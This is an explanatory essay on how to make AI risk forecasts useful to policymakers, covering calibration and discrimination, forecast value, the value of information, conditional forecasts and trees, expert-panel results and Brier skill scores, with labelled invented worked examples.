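# Communicating the decision value of AI risk forecasts to policymakers

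## What AI risk forecasts are and what makes one useful

An AI risk forecast is a stated probability that a defined AI capability, incident or harm will occur by a stated date, for example, "There is a 15% chance that a cyberattack run mainly by an AI system will shut down a hospital before the end of 2027." "AI may endanger hospitals" is too vague to count, because no event could prove it wrong and an official can't judge from it how worried to be. Experts often prefer vague statements. Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania professor who has studied forecasting for decades, said on a June 2026 panel that phrases like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, and that high-status experts have little reason to commit to a number because a wrong one would damage their reputation (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

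Some forecasts concern capabilities, meaning what AI systems will be able to do. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (a famous open question in mathematics with a million-dollar prize) that year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites that number as one of many cases in which forecasters underestimated AI. Other forecasts concern incidents, which are specific harmful events like the hospital attack above, whose 15% is invented. Forecasters can usually find earlier cases of such incidents to count. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes AI companies' findings that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. A third kind of forecast concerns catastrophe. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a survey of 352 AI researchers whose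 questions included whether AI will kill all humans, an event with no earlier cases to count.

### Who makes the forecasts and who reads them

Many of the best-known forecasts come from expert panels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers. Their median estimate for when machines will outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey one year before. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap arises because full automation also requires employers to deploy the machines, but wording alone can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years. Other panels, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly survey the same kind of expert.

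Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Tetlock, who identified them, credits their results to habits of mind (thinking in probabilities, revising when new evidence arrives) rather than inside knowledge. Prediction platforms accept forecasts from anyone. Metaculus users submit probabilities, while Polymarket traders bet money on contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. Modellers extrapolate from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computation that developers use for training. The central estimates for human-level AI from these models and from prediction markets fall in the 2030s, well before the experts' median.

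The newest forecasters are AI systems. The company Cassi AI built one that breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information and filters it for relevance. It then collects probabilities from several language models, and another model evaluates the reasoning and produces a final probability.

AI risk forecasts are useful to both governments and AI companies. Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at a 2023 summit of world leaders, and its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for ministers, who may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive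 data. Sarma and colleagues write mainly for American executive agencies, Congress and security officials. In 2025, twelve AI companies published or updated plans for managing risk as their models improve. A company safety team that wants a safeguard ready before a dangerous capability arrives needs some idea of when to expect it.

### Base rates, calibration and discrimination

Suppose that developers release 20 AI models over two years, and that three forecasters answer the same question about each: will criminals use this model in a reported cyberattack within six months? Criminals go on to use six of the twenty. The base rate, which is how often the event happens over the cases considered, is 6 in 20, or 30%. (Weather forecasters call it climatology.)

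Suppose a forecaster, Ada, gives every model a 30% risk, and the event she is forecasting happens for 30% of them. Her forecasts are calibrated, but nobody can use them to tell which models to watch.

Ben gives ten models a 50% probability, and criminals use five of them. He gives the other ten 10%, and criminals use one. He is calibrated too, at both levels. He also discriminates, meaning he gives higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to those where it doesn't. On average, he gave 43% to the models that criminals used and 24% to the rest.

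Carla gives a 20% chance of criminal use to each of the six models that criminals go on to use, and 10% to each of the fourteen that they leave alone. Her discrimination is perfect, but her calibration is terrible, because the events she gave a 20% chance happened every time.

Judging either property takes a record of many forecasts. If AI solves a Millennium Problem after forecasters gave it a 5% chance, that alone doesn't show they were wrong, because one in twenty events given that chance should happen. On ordinary subjects the record is good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reported in October 2026 on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. On AI the record is smaller and worse.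 Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration, and according to Alexander the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Repeated misses in the same direction are much stronger evidence of a problem with the forecasts than any single miss.

### Accuracy and value

A forecast's accuracy is distinct from its value, which is what a particular person gains by acting on it. The standard account of the difference comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three things that people mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they report. Quality is the match between the forecasts and what then happens, and it covers both calibration and discrimination. Value is the extra benefit, economic or otherwise,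 that decision-makers get from using the forecasts.

Consistency is easy to overlook. An analyst who privately thinks the risk is 10% but writes 2% to avoid looking alarmist has given an inconsistent forecast, and an outsider would have difficulty detecting this. Brooks and Doswell (1996) had to leave consistency out when they used Murphy's scheme to evaluate a set of weather forecasts. In a passage Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Murphy called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" that generally does the greatest possible damage to quality and value. By that standard, an adviser who thinks an event is 70% likely but tells a minister it will happen has given a bad forecast, even if the event happens.

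A forecast's quality does not always match its value. The Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use. It also describes a computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots. That forecast scores poorly on standard measures, but a forecaster writing a public warning for the region might find it very valuable.

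The three invented forecasters illustrate the same point with numbers. Suppose a hospital group can pay for extra monitoring against attacks that use a particular AI model. Monitoring costs little compared with the damage from an attack, so the group pays whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 15%. For a small clinic, monitoring costs more relative to what it would lose, so it pays only above 40%.

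| Forecaster | Average squared error (lower is better) | Hospital group, acts above 15% | Clinic, acts above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.21 | monitors 20 models, covers 6 of the 6 that criminals use | monitors none |
| Ben | 0.17 | monitors 10, covers 5 of 6 | monitors 10, covers 5 of 6 |
| Carla | 0.20 | monitors 6, covers 6 of 6 | monitors none |

Ben has the best accuracy score, but the hospital group should prefer Carla, whose forecasts lead it to monitor exactly the right six models. The clinic should prefer Ben, because Carla's forecasts never go above 20%, which is too low for the clinic to act on. If the clinic knew Carla's record, it could learn to read her 20% as near certainty, but that takes a long record, which forecasters of AI risk seldom have. Ada is calibrated, but her forecasts have no value to either of them, because they lead to the same decisions as knowing the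 base rate. Murphy described the general result: the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and may not even be monotonic unless one accounts for the several aspects of quality, so a forecaster can improve on a single accuracy score and become less useful to somebody.

Real weather forecasts behave this way. Palmer and Richardson (2014) open *Decisions, decisions…!* with Murphy's summary, "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." They compared two European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts products on whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day in the summer of 2014. One was a single high-resolution forecast, and the other was an ensemble, a set of many runs from which users can read off a probability. The single forecast had no value for users whose protection was very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss, because they did better by following the base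 rate and always doing the same thing. The ensemble helped a much wider range of users.

A forecast can be excellent and still useless to someone whose choice it cannot change. If the law required the hospital group to monitor every model, even Carla's forecasts would be of no use to it. An official who would fund a programme at either 40% or 60% would not make a better decision after a year of careful work to find out which number is right, whereas moving an estimate from 12% to 6% could reverse a decision.

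Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI forecasts should work through probabilities at all. They advise planners to use forecasts as material for scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They argue, in part, that an official who hears "20%" learns little about whether any action would change that probability. Their advice is sound when the harm is grave and the same preparation makes sense at 3% and at 30%. It is less helpful to someone with a fixed budget and five plausible scenarios, who must weigh their likelihoods and will rely on gut feeling if nobody supplies figures.

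### How close AI forecasters come to superforecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters very quickly. The main evidence is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as stock prices and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions about real-world events, taken from prediction platforms. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, where perfect foresight would score 100 and always answering 50% would score 50.

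The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that the best model was clearly less accurate than superforecasters, with an average squared error of 0.101 against their 0.081, and projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, a little ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap of that size would often arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters. On market questions, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median. By 11 August, the market scores were 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*.

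The superforecasters in this comparison answered once, in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answer different questions today. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using these old answers as the baseline, and its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the humans worked under time pressure and without the teams in which superforecasters do best. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objections are fair, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

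Metaculus avoids the problem by giving professionals and bots the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that a team of ten professionals beat the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Humans still took the top four individual places. Together with ForecastBench, these results make rough parity on ordinary questions hard to dispute.

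Prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, as Alexander points out, so a ministry asking about a narrow AI risk will often have no market price to start from. AI forecasters may be less accurate without one. For each market question, ForecastBench shows participants the market price from the day it put the question set together, ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by submitting that price unchanged, and none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. Those models lack the research tools that Cassi adds, so the drop for the best systems may be much smaller. An AI forecaster does save the ministry the weeks and thousands of dollars that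 a team of superforecasters would take.

All these results concern quality. Judging what a forecast is worth requires comparing it with what its user would otherwise have relied on, and there are three established ways to do that. The Brier skill score is the fraction by which a forecaster's accuracy improves on that of a simple reference forecast, often the base rate. Relative economic value is the saving a forecast brings to a user with particular costs and losses, as a share of the saving a perfect forecast would bring. Weather roulette, a betting game, expresses skill as the return on money staked against the reference forecast.

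## Choosing questions that bear on a decision

All three measures need a forecast, so someone first has to decide which event is worth forecasting. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's director of research, said on the Harvard Kennedy School panel that researchers often start from the academic literature, which may not be a good way to find policy-relevant questions. He would start from the questions policymakers already care about.

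One way to find questions that bear on a decision is to start with the decision. An analyst lists the official's options, including doing nothing, and the date by which the official must choose. The analyst then looks for an uncertain fact that would change the official's choice. For example, a health ministry that has to decide by 31 March whether to buy backup systems might choose differently, depending on the costs, if it knew the answer to "Will an AI-run cyberattack shut down one of our hospitals in the next two years?" A broader question, such as "How dangerous will AI be in 2030?", has no bearing on any particular choice.

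### The value of information

Suppose the ministry can buy two years of backup for $4 million. An attack would cost $100 million without the backup and nothing with it. The ministry's advisers put the chance of an attack in those two years at 20%, so the expected cost of going without the backup is $20 million, and the ministry intends to buy it.

A forecasting firm offers to spend a month refining the 20% estimate. The advisers think the firm will arrive at either 10% or 30%, with equal probability. Going without backup would then have an expected cost of $10 million or $30 million. Buying backup is cheaper in both cases. The ministry will therefore buy it regardless of the forecast, so even an accurate forecast is worth nothing to the ministry.

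The value of information is the amount a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning something before choosing. It equals the expected cost of the best option today minus the average expected cost of the best option after each possible finding, weighted by the chance of that finding. Here both figures are $4 million, so the value is zero.

Other studies would be worth paying for:

| What the ministry could learn by 31 March | Expected cost if it chooses now | Expected cost if it learns first | Value of information |
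|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of an attack is 10% or 30% | $4.0m | $4.0m | $0 |
| The chance of an attack is 2% or 38% | $4.0m | $3.0m | $1.0m |
| Whether the backup works, if there is a 10% chance that it doesn't | $6.0m | $5.6m | $0.4m |

If the firm could move the estimate to 2% or 38%, the ministry would skip the backup at 2%, where the expected loss is $2 million. That would save it $2 million half the time. A test of the backup is also worth more than the firm's original offer, although it doesn't measure how likely an attack is. None of these findings would help with this decision if they arrived on 1 April.

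Officials should sometimes stop asking whether an event will happen. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the same panel that disaster managers should assume "the bad thing is going to happen" and judge themselves on whether 100,000 people die or 4,000. An official who already assumes this gains little from a more precise probability of the disaster, and much more from a forecast of how many lives each preparation would save.

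### Forecasts with and without the policy

Policies usually reduce a risk by an uncertain amount. An official therefore needs two conditional forecasts, one of the probability of the harm if the government adopts the policy and one of the probability if it doesn't. The difference is the policy's estimated effect, which the official can weigh against its cost.

In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues recommended that American policymakers ask forecasters how AI timelines or capabilities would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. They think officials have made too little use of forecasts and would use them more if forecasters answered such questions. They expect this to need direction from senior officials.

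A study that the University of Queensland (2026) publicised in June includes a pair of this kind. Experts judged 24 categories of AI risk for the period from 2025 to 2030. They put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10% for 18 categories if nobody acts to reduce the risks, and for 5 if organisations and governments adopt "pragmatic mitigations". According to MIT Sloan, these were cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks, and the experts gave their judgments over several rounds.

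The fall from 18 to 5 is a reason to think that affordable measures could reduce the risks a lot, but it is little help to a minister who can fund only one, because the experts judged the whole bundle at once. Counting risks above a threshold also hides the size of each change, because a risk that falls from 11% to 9% counts the same as one that falls from 40% to 9%. A pair of forecasts is more useful when the condition is a single measure, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper on AI-assisted biological attacks and the safeguards against them.

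Conditional forecasts can mislead because the condition may be evidence about the outcome as well as a possible cause of it. Alexander gives the example of someone asking in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The right answer may be yes even if Democrats do the economy no harm, because voters may elect them in response to an economy that is already bad.

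Conditions like that are common in AI policy because governments tend to act when they see danger. Suppose next year's AI models have a 50% chance of being dangerous, and the government will restrict their release with 80% probability if they are dangerous and 20% if they are not. The invented figures below are the chances of a serious incident.

| | Government restricts release | Government doesn't |
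|---|---|---|
| Models turn out dangerous | 20% | 30% |
| Models turn out fairly safe | 2% | 4% |
| Accurate conditional forecast | 16% | 9% |
| Forecast with the same mix of models in both columns | 11% | 17% |

The restriction lowers the risk for both kinds of model. But the government mostly restricts dangerous models, so they make up four in five of the cases with a restriction and one in five of the cases without. An official who read the accurate conditional forecasts as the effect of the policy would think that restriction nearly doubles the risk, when it cuts the risk by about a third.

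The remedy is to hold the other relevant facts fixed, as in the table's last row. Alexander notes that this means forecasting every combination of them. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask of people but would only somewhat raise the cost of using an AI forecaster. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, as a test bed, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect.

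An easier precaution is to keep the condition close to the official's own decision. The condition "if the minister signs this order on 31 March" is weaker evidence of hidden danger than "if any government restricts a model by 2030", because the forecaster already knows most of what the minister will know in March.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, since only one of the two conditions comes true. Prediction markets have been slow to offer them, partly because they must refund the bets when the condition fails. AI forecasters will answer any number of them, but when the institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the best superforecasters were still ahead on conditional questions, so an official shouldn't assume that AI matches them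 on policy pairs because it does on ordinary questions.

### Conditional trees

An official may care about an outcome decades away without knowing which nearer events to watch. Conditional trees help identify those events by linking the outcome to earlier events and recording how much each one raises or lowers the outcome's probability. In an example from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a vaccinated person is half as likely as average to catch an infection, and learning that this person has been exposed makes infection 3.5 times as likely. McCaslin and colleagues tested the method for the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

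The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, usually for an hour. Each gave a probability of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, with AI a proximate cause. They then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and that would change that probability a lot. They did the same for later dates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction forecast would change if it happened and if it didn't.

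McCaslin and colleagues score a question by how far its answer would move a forecaster's belief about an outcome, averaged over the possible answers. They measure this with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a question about whether event c will happen and an outcome U, the score is P(c) × KL(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U given not c), P(U)). Dividing this by the largest score possible for that forecaster gives the share of uncertainty about the outcome that the answer would remove on average. For example, if a forecaster puts the outcome at 10%, and would move to 30% after an event with a 20% chance and to 5% without it, the question scores about 14%.

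Real scores were lower. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. The best of the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%. Nine of the 13 tree questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The size of that advantage is very uncertain because there were only eight raters and some of their forecasts took a minute or less, but the results still show that popularity is a poor guide to which questions are worth forecasting.

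McCaslin and colleagues' "value of information" score measures a change in belief about extinction, which helps an official only if it changes a choice. A ministry could adapt the method by replacing extinction with the fact on which its own decision depends. The links in a tree need not be causal. An event that raises the extinction forecast may be only a warning sign, in which case preventing it might not reduce the risk. The method is also labor-intensive, and these questions drew on more than 20 interviews. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the extinction question and its four strongest indicators, singly and as conditional pairs.

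### What the ninth wave of the expert panel found

Few ministries will commission their own trees, and many will start from published forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. About half the experts gave more than 62% and half gave less, so the figure is not the share of experts who expect the event.

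The two thresholds, 50 deaths and $100 billion in damage, are very unequal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion in damage. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths, and 50 deaths to only $110 million. The 62% is therefore probably mostly the chance of an event closer in size to a bad plane crash, and a treasury worried about $100 billion losses should not use it. The sector matters too. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They expected transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation less often, so a transport ministry should apply only a fraction of the 62% to its own sector.

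The panel also gave forecasts of a global catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Some of these depend on how fast AI advances by 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median experts' probabilities were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
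|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk is five times as high under rapid progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Many forecasters attributed the difference to governments and society having less time to adapt when progress is faster. But the speed of progress is not itself a policy, so a minister considering a limit on the computing power used in training would also need to know how much the limit would slow progress. The panel did not forecast that.

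The minister would also need forecasts of AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the panel's tenth wave, reports that experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Anyone who reads only the ninth wave will see a case for slowing AI that leaves out the main drawback of doing so.

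Other questions in the wave are closer to ordinary budget decisions. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2028, the median expert expects $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. A police force could use these forecasts to decide how many fraud investigators to train, if it would train a different number at $50 billion than at $35 billion.

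Whether a question is useful can depend on its exact wording. The median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models. A foreign hospital that relied on one of them would still have lost access, so it would have needed a question about access.

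### From 2050 to a policy window

A forecast for 2050 is hard to use in a two-year budget, but the panel also forecast the timing. Both experts and superforecasters put the chance that the harm event happens by 2031, given that it happens by 2050, at 25%, and the chance that it happens by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% chance of the event by 2050 gives about 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155) and 31% by 2035. For superforecasters, the figures are 17.5% and 35%.

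Assuming the same chance every year gives an estimate for a still shorter window. "By 2031" could mean the start or the end of that year. If it means the start, the window was about four and a half years long when the survey took place, and a 16% chance over that window is just under 4% a year. A 62% chance by the end of 2050 is also just under 4% a year, since 1 − (1 − 0.62)^(1/24.5) = 0.039. On that reading, the timing forecasts fit a roughly constant risk, and the chance over a two-year budget is about 7%. Dividing 62% by 24.5 years would give 2.5% a year, which is too low because the chance of at least one event grows more slowly as it becomes likelier that one has already happened.

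Multiplying medians is only an approximation, because the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Suppose one expert gives a 30% chance by 2050 and puts a quarter of that before 2031, another gives 62% and puts a tenth there, and a third gives 90% and puts half there. The medians are 62% and a quarter, which multiply to about 16%. But the experts' own chances before 2031 are 7.5%, about 6% and 45%, so the median is 7.5%. If the same answers were paired differently, the median could be 22.5%. Someone with the individual answers should multiply each expert's pair first and then take the median. Better still, the survey could ask directly about the years that matter to the ministry.

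### Scenarios and plain probabilities

Some policy choices hardly depend on when transformative AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues list policies that make sense whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as building government expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. Strict near-term safety requirements, by contrast, make sense only if AI advances quickly, and a wait-and-see approach to workers who may lose their jobs makes sense only if it doesn't. A better estimate of the date could therefore help a government a great deal in deciding whether to impose strict requirements this year. It helps little in deciding whether to hire evaluators, though it may affect how many to hire.

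The right event to forecast also differs between departments. Sarma and colleagues think security policy should respond when a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if few people can use it yet, while help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages. But they add that enhanced unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up. If a labour ministry needs three years to prepare but would see layoffs only a few months before they became widespread, it has to act on a forecast.

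Forecasts can be used to structure scenarios. Planners choose futures that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for, including some in which AI advances very quickly. They then develop responses to each, with triggers for reassessing the plan. The exercise is a good way to discover options. For example, a ministry that had never considered an attack on a hospital might add backup systems to its list of options.

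Scenario planning can't settle whether to buy a safeguard. The health ministry's backup costs 4% of the loss it would prevent, so it is worth buying if the chance of an attack is 38% but not if it is 2%. An adviser could honestly call an attack "plausible" at either probability.

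## Scoring a record with the Brier skill score

A health ministry that would buy backup systems at a forecast of 38% but not at 2% needs a reason to trust the forecaster. The best reason is a record of earlier forecasts on questions whose outcomes are now known.

The most common way to score such a record is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event 30% scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if it happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared gap for "no", which doubles every figure. Some forecasters still use it, so anyone comparing two published scores should check which version each one is.)

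Suppose that each month for ten months, forecaster A gives each of ten sectors of the economy a probability of a serious AI incident. That makes 100 forecasts, one per sector-month. Serious incidents happen in 10 of the 100 sector-months.

| A's forecast | Sector-months | With an incident | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 6 × 0.49 + 14 × 0.09 = 4.20 |
| 5% | 80 | 4 | 4 × 0.9025 + 76 × 0.0025 = 3.80 |

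The squared gaps add up to 8.00, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.080.

A's Brier score of 0.080 means little on its own, because a low score is easy to get when events are rare. Someone who gave 10% every time would score (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.090. The Brier skill score compares A with this reference forecast. A's skill score is 1 − 0.080/0.090 = 0.11, which means A's Brier score is 11% lower than the reference's. A perfect forecaster would get 1, and a forecaster worse than the reference would get a negative number. Ben, who forecast criminal use of 20 AI models, had a much worse Brier score than A, at 0.17. But criminals used 30% of those models, so a reference forecast of 30% every time would score 0.21, and Ben's skill score is 0.19, higher than A's.

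A's skill score is only 0.11, even though six of the ten incidents fell in the 20 months when A raised the warning. Skill scores for rare events are usually low, because a score near 1 requires forecasts of almost 100% in the ten months with incidents and almost 0% in the other ninety. The skill score also averages over users with different protection costs, so it can understate the value of A's forecasts to some of them.

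### Why forecasters do best by being honest

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. Given that belief, the squared gap will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters expect their lowest, and therefore best, score when they report what they believe. A score with this property is called proper. An analyst who thinks a risk is 10% but reports 2% to avoid looking alarmist has an expected score of 0.0964 instead of 0.0900.

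Some scores look sensible but are not proper. If an assessor averaged the gaps between forecasts and outcomes without squaring them, A would score 0.16, and someone who said 0% every month would win with 0.10. Under that rule, a forecaster would get the best expected score by answering 0% for any event less likely than not, which includes most of the AI risks a ministry would ask about.

A prize for finishing first can undo the benefit of a proper score. A forecaster who wants to beat a hundred similar forecasters has to stand out, and the easiest way is to exaggerate their probabilities and hope to be right. A ministry that pays for forecasts should pay according to the score rather than give one large prize to the winner.

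### Splitting the score into its parts

Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who separated a forecast's quality from its value, showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

To calculate the parts, an assessor groups the forecasts by probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's probability and how often the event happened in that group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often the event happened in each group and how often it happened overall. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and no forecaster can change it.

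A's calibration error is zero because incidents occurred in 6 of the 20 months forecast at 30% and in 4 of the 80 forecast at 5%. Discrimination is 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.010, and base-rate uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. The Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.010 + 0.090 = 0.080, the same as before.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
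|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.19 |
| Carla | 0.199 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.199 | 0.05 |
| A | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.11 |
| A, if exaggerating | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.099 | −0.10 |

In the last row, A picks the same months but says 60% instead of 30% and 1% instead of 5%. The skill score falls below zero, so A does worse than someone who always says 10%, although A knows as much as before.

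The split matters to an official because a ministry can correct poor calibration itself if it has enough past forecasts. It can read A's exaggerated 60% as 30%, for example, but it cannot correct a lack of discrimination like Ada's.

### What to compare the forecaster with

The 10% reference relies on hindsight, since nobody knew at the start that incidents would come in 10% of the months. An assessor might instead use the rate from two years earlier, say 3%. A constant forecast of c scores 0.090 + (c − 0.10)² on this record, so the 3% reference scores 0.095, and A's skill rises from 0.11 to 0.16 even though A's forecasts are the same.

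This problem is serious for AI incidents because the yearly count is rising. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, lists 233 incidents for 2024, and the yearly count began to rise much faster around 2021. In January 2026, a group of modellers fitted a Poisson regression (a standard method for counts of events) to the database and projected 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. That is growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years.

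Some of that growth may come from increased reporting. The modellers say that they forecast recorded incidents rather than harm, and that one person compiled about half of the reports. If a new law required every hospital to report AI errors, the count would jump even if hospitals became safer, and a forecaster who saw the law coming would look skilled at predicting danger.

The choice of reference also affects how impressive the projection looks. To test their method, the modellers fitted it to earlier years, predicted 2022 to 2024, and compared the predictions with a baseline that extended the recent average. Their method didn't beat the baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. An average of past years will be too low when counts are climbing, so the 2024 result mainly shows that the modellers allowed for growth. A tougher baseline would assume that the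 latest growth rate continues. The modellers also used the errors from this test to set the width of their uncertainty ranges, so the test isn't an independent check on those ranges.

The same thing could happen to A. Suppose the 20 months at 30% were the last two months in all ten sectors, after newspapers had started to cover AI incidents heavily. A reference that followed the rise in reporting would give the same forecasts as A, 5% for the first eight months and 30% for the last two.

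| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | A's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% every month (rate from two years earlier) | 0.095 | 0.16 |
| 10% every month (rate over the whole record) | 0.090 | 0.11 |
| 5% for eight months, then 30% (follows the rise in reporting) | 0.080 | 0 |

The score would also overstate A's skill if all A's warnings were for two sectors that everyone already knew had three times as many incidents as the rest. The fair reference would then be each sector's own usual rate.

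A ministry can protect itself by choosing as its reference, before forecasting starts, the strongest simple forecast it could have made itself. For AI incidents, that is usually a trend for each sector. It also helps to ask about events that somebody will report whatever the reporting rules are, such as an AI-run attack that closes an emergency department for a day.

### How much of the skill is luck

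With only ten incidents, chance can change the skill score a lot. If two of the six incidents in A's 30% months had fallen in 5% months instead, A's Brier score would have been 0.090 and the skill score zero. If two more incidents had fallen in 30% months instead of 5% months, the skill score would have been 0.22. Changes of this size are common. If the true chance of an incident is 30% in each of the 20 months, four or fewer of those months will have an incident about 24% of the time.

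A's average lead over the reference is 0.010 per forecast, and its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in that average) is about 0.009. At the same average lead, A would need roughly 300 sector-months, with about 30 incidents, for the lead to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. This assumes the sector-months are independent. If one flaw in a widely used AI model can cause incidents in several sectors at once, A needs an even longer record.

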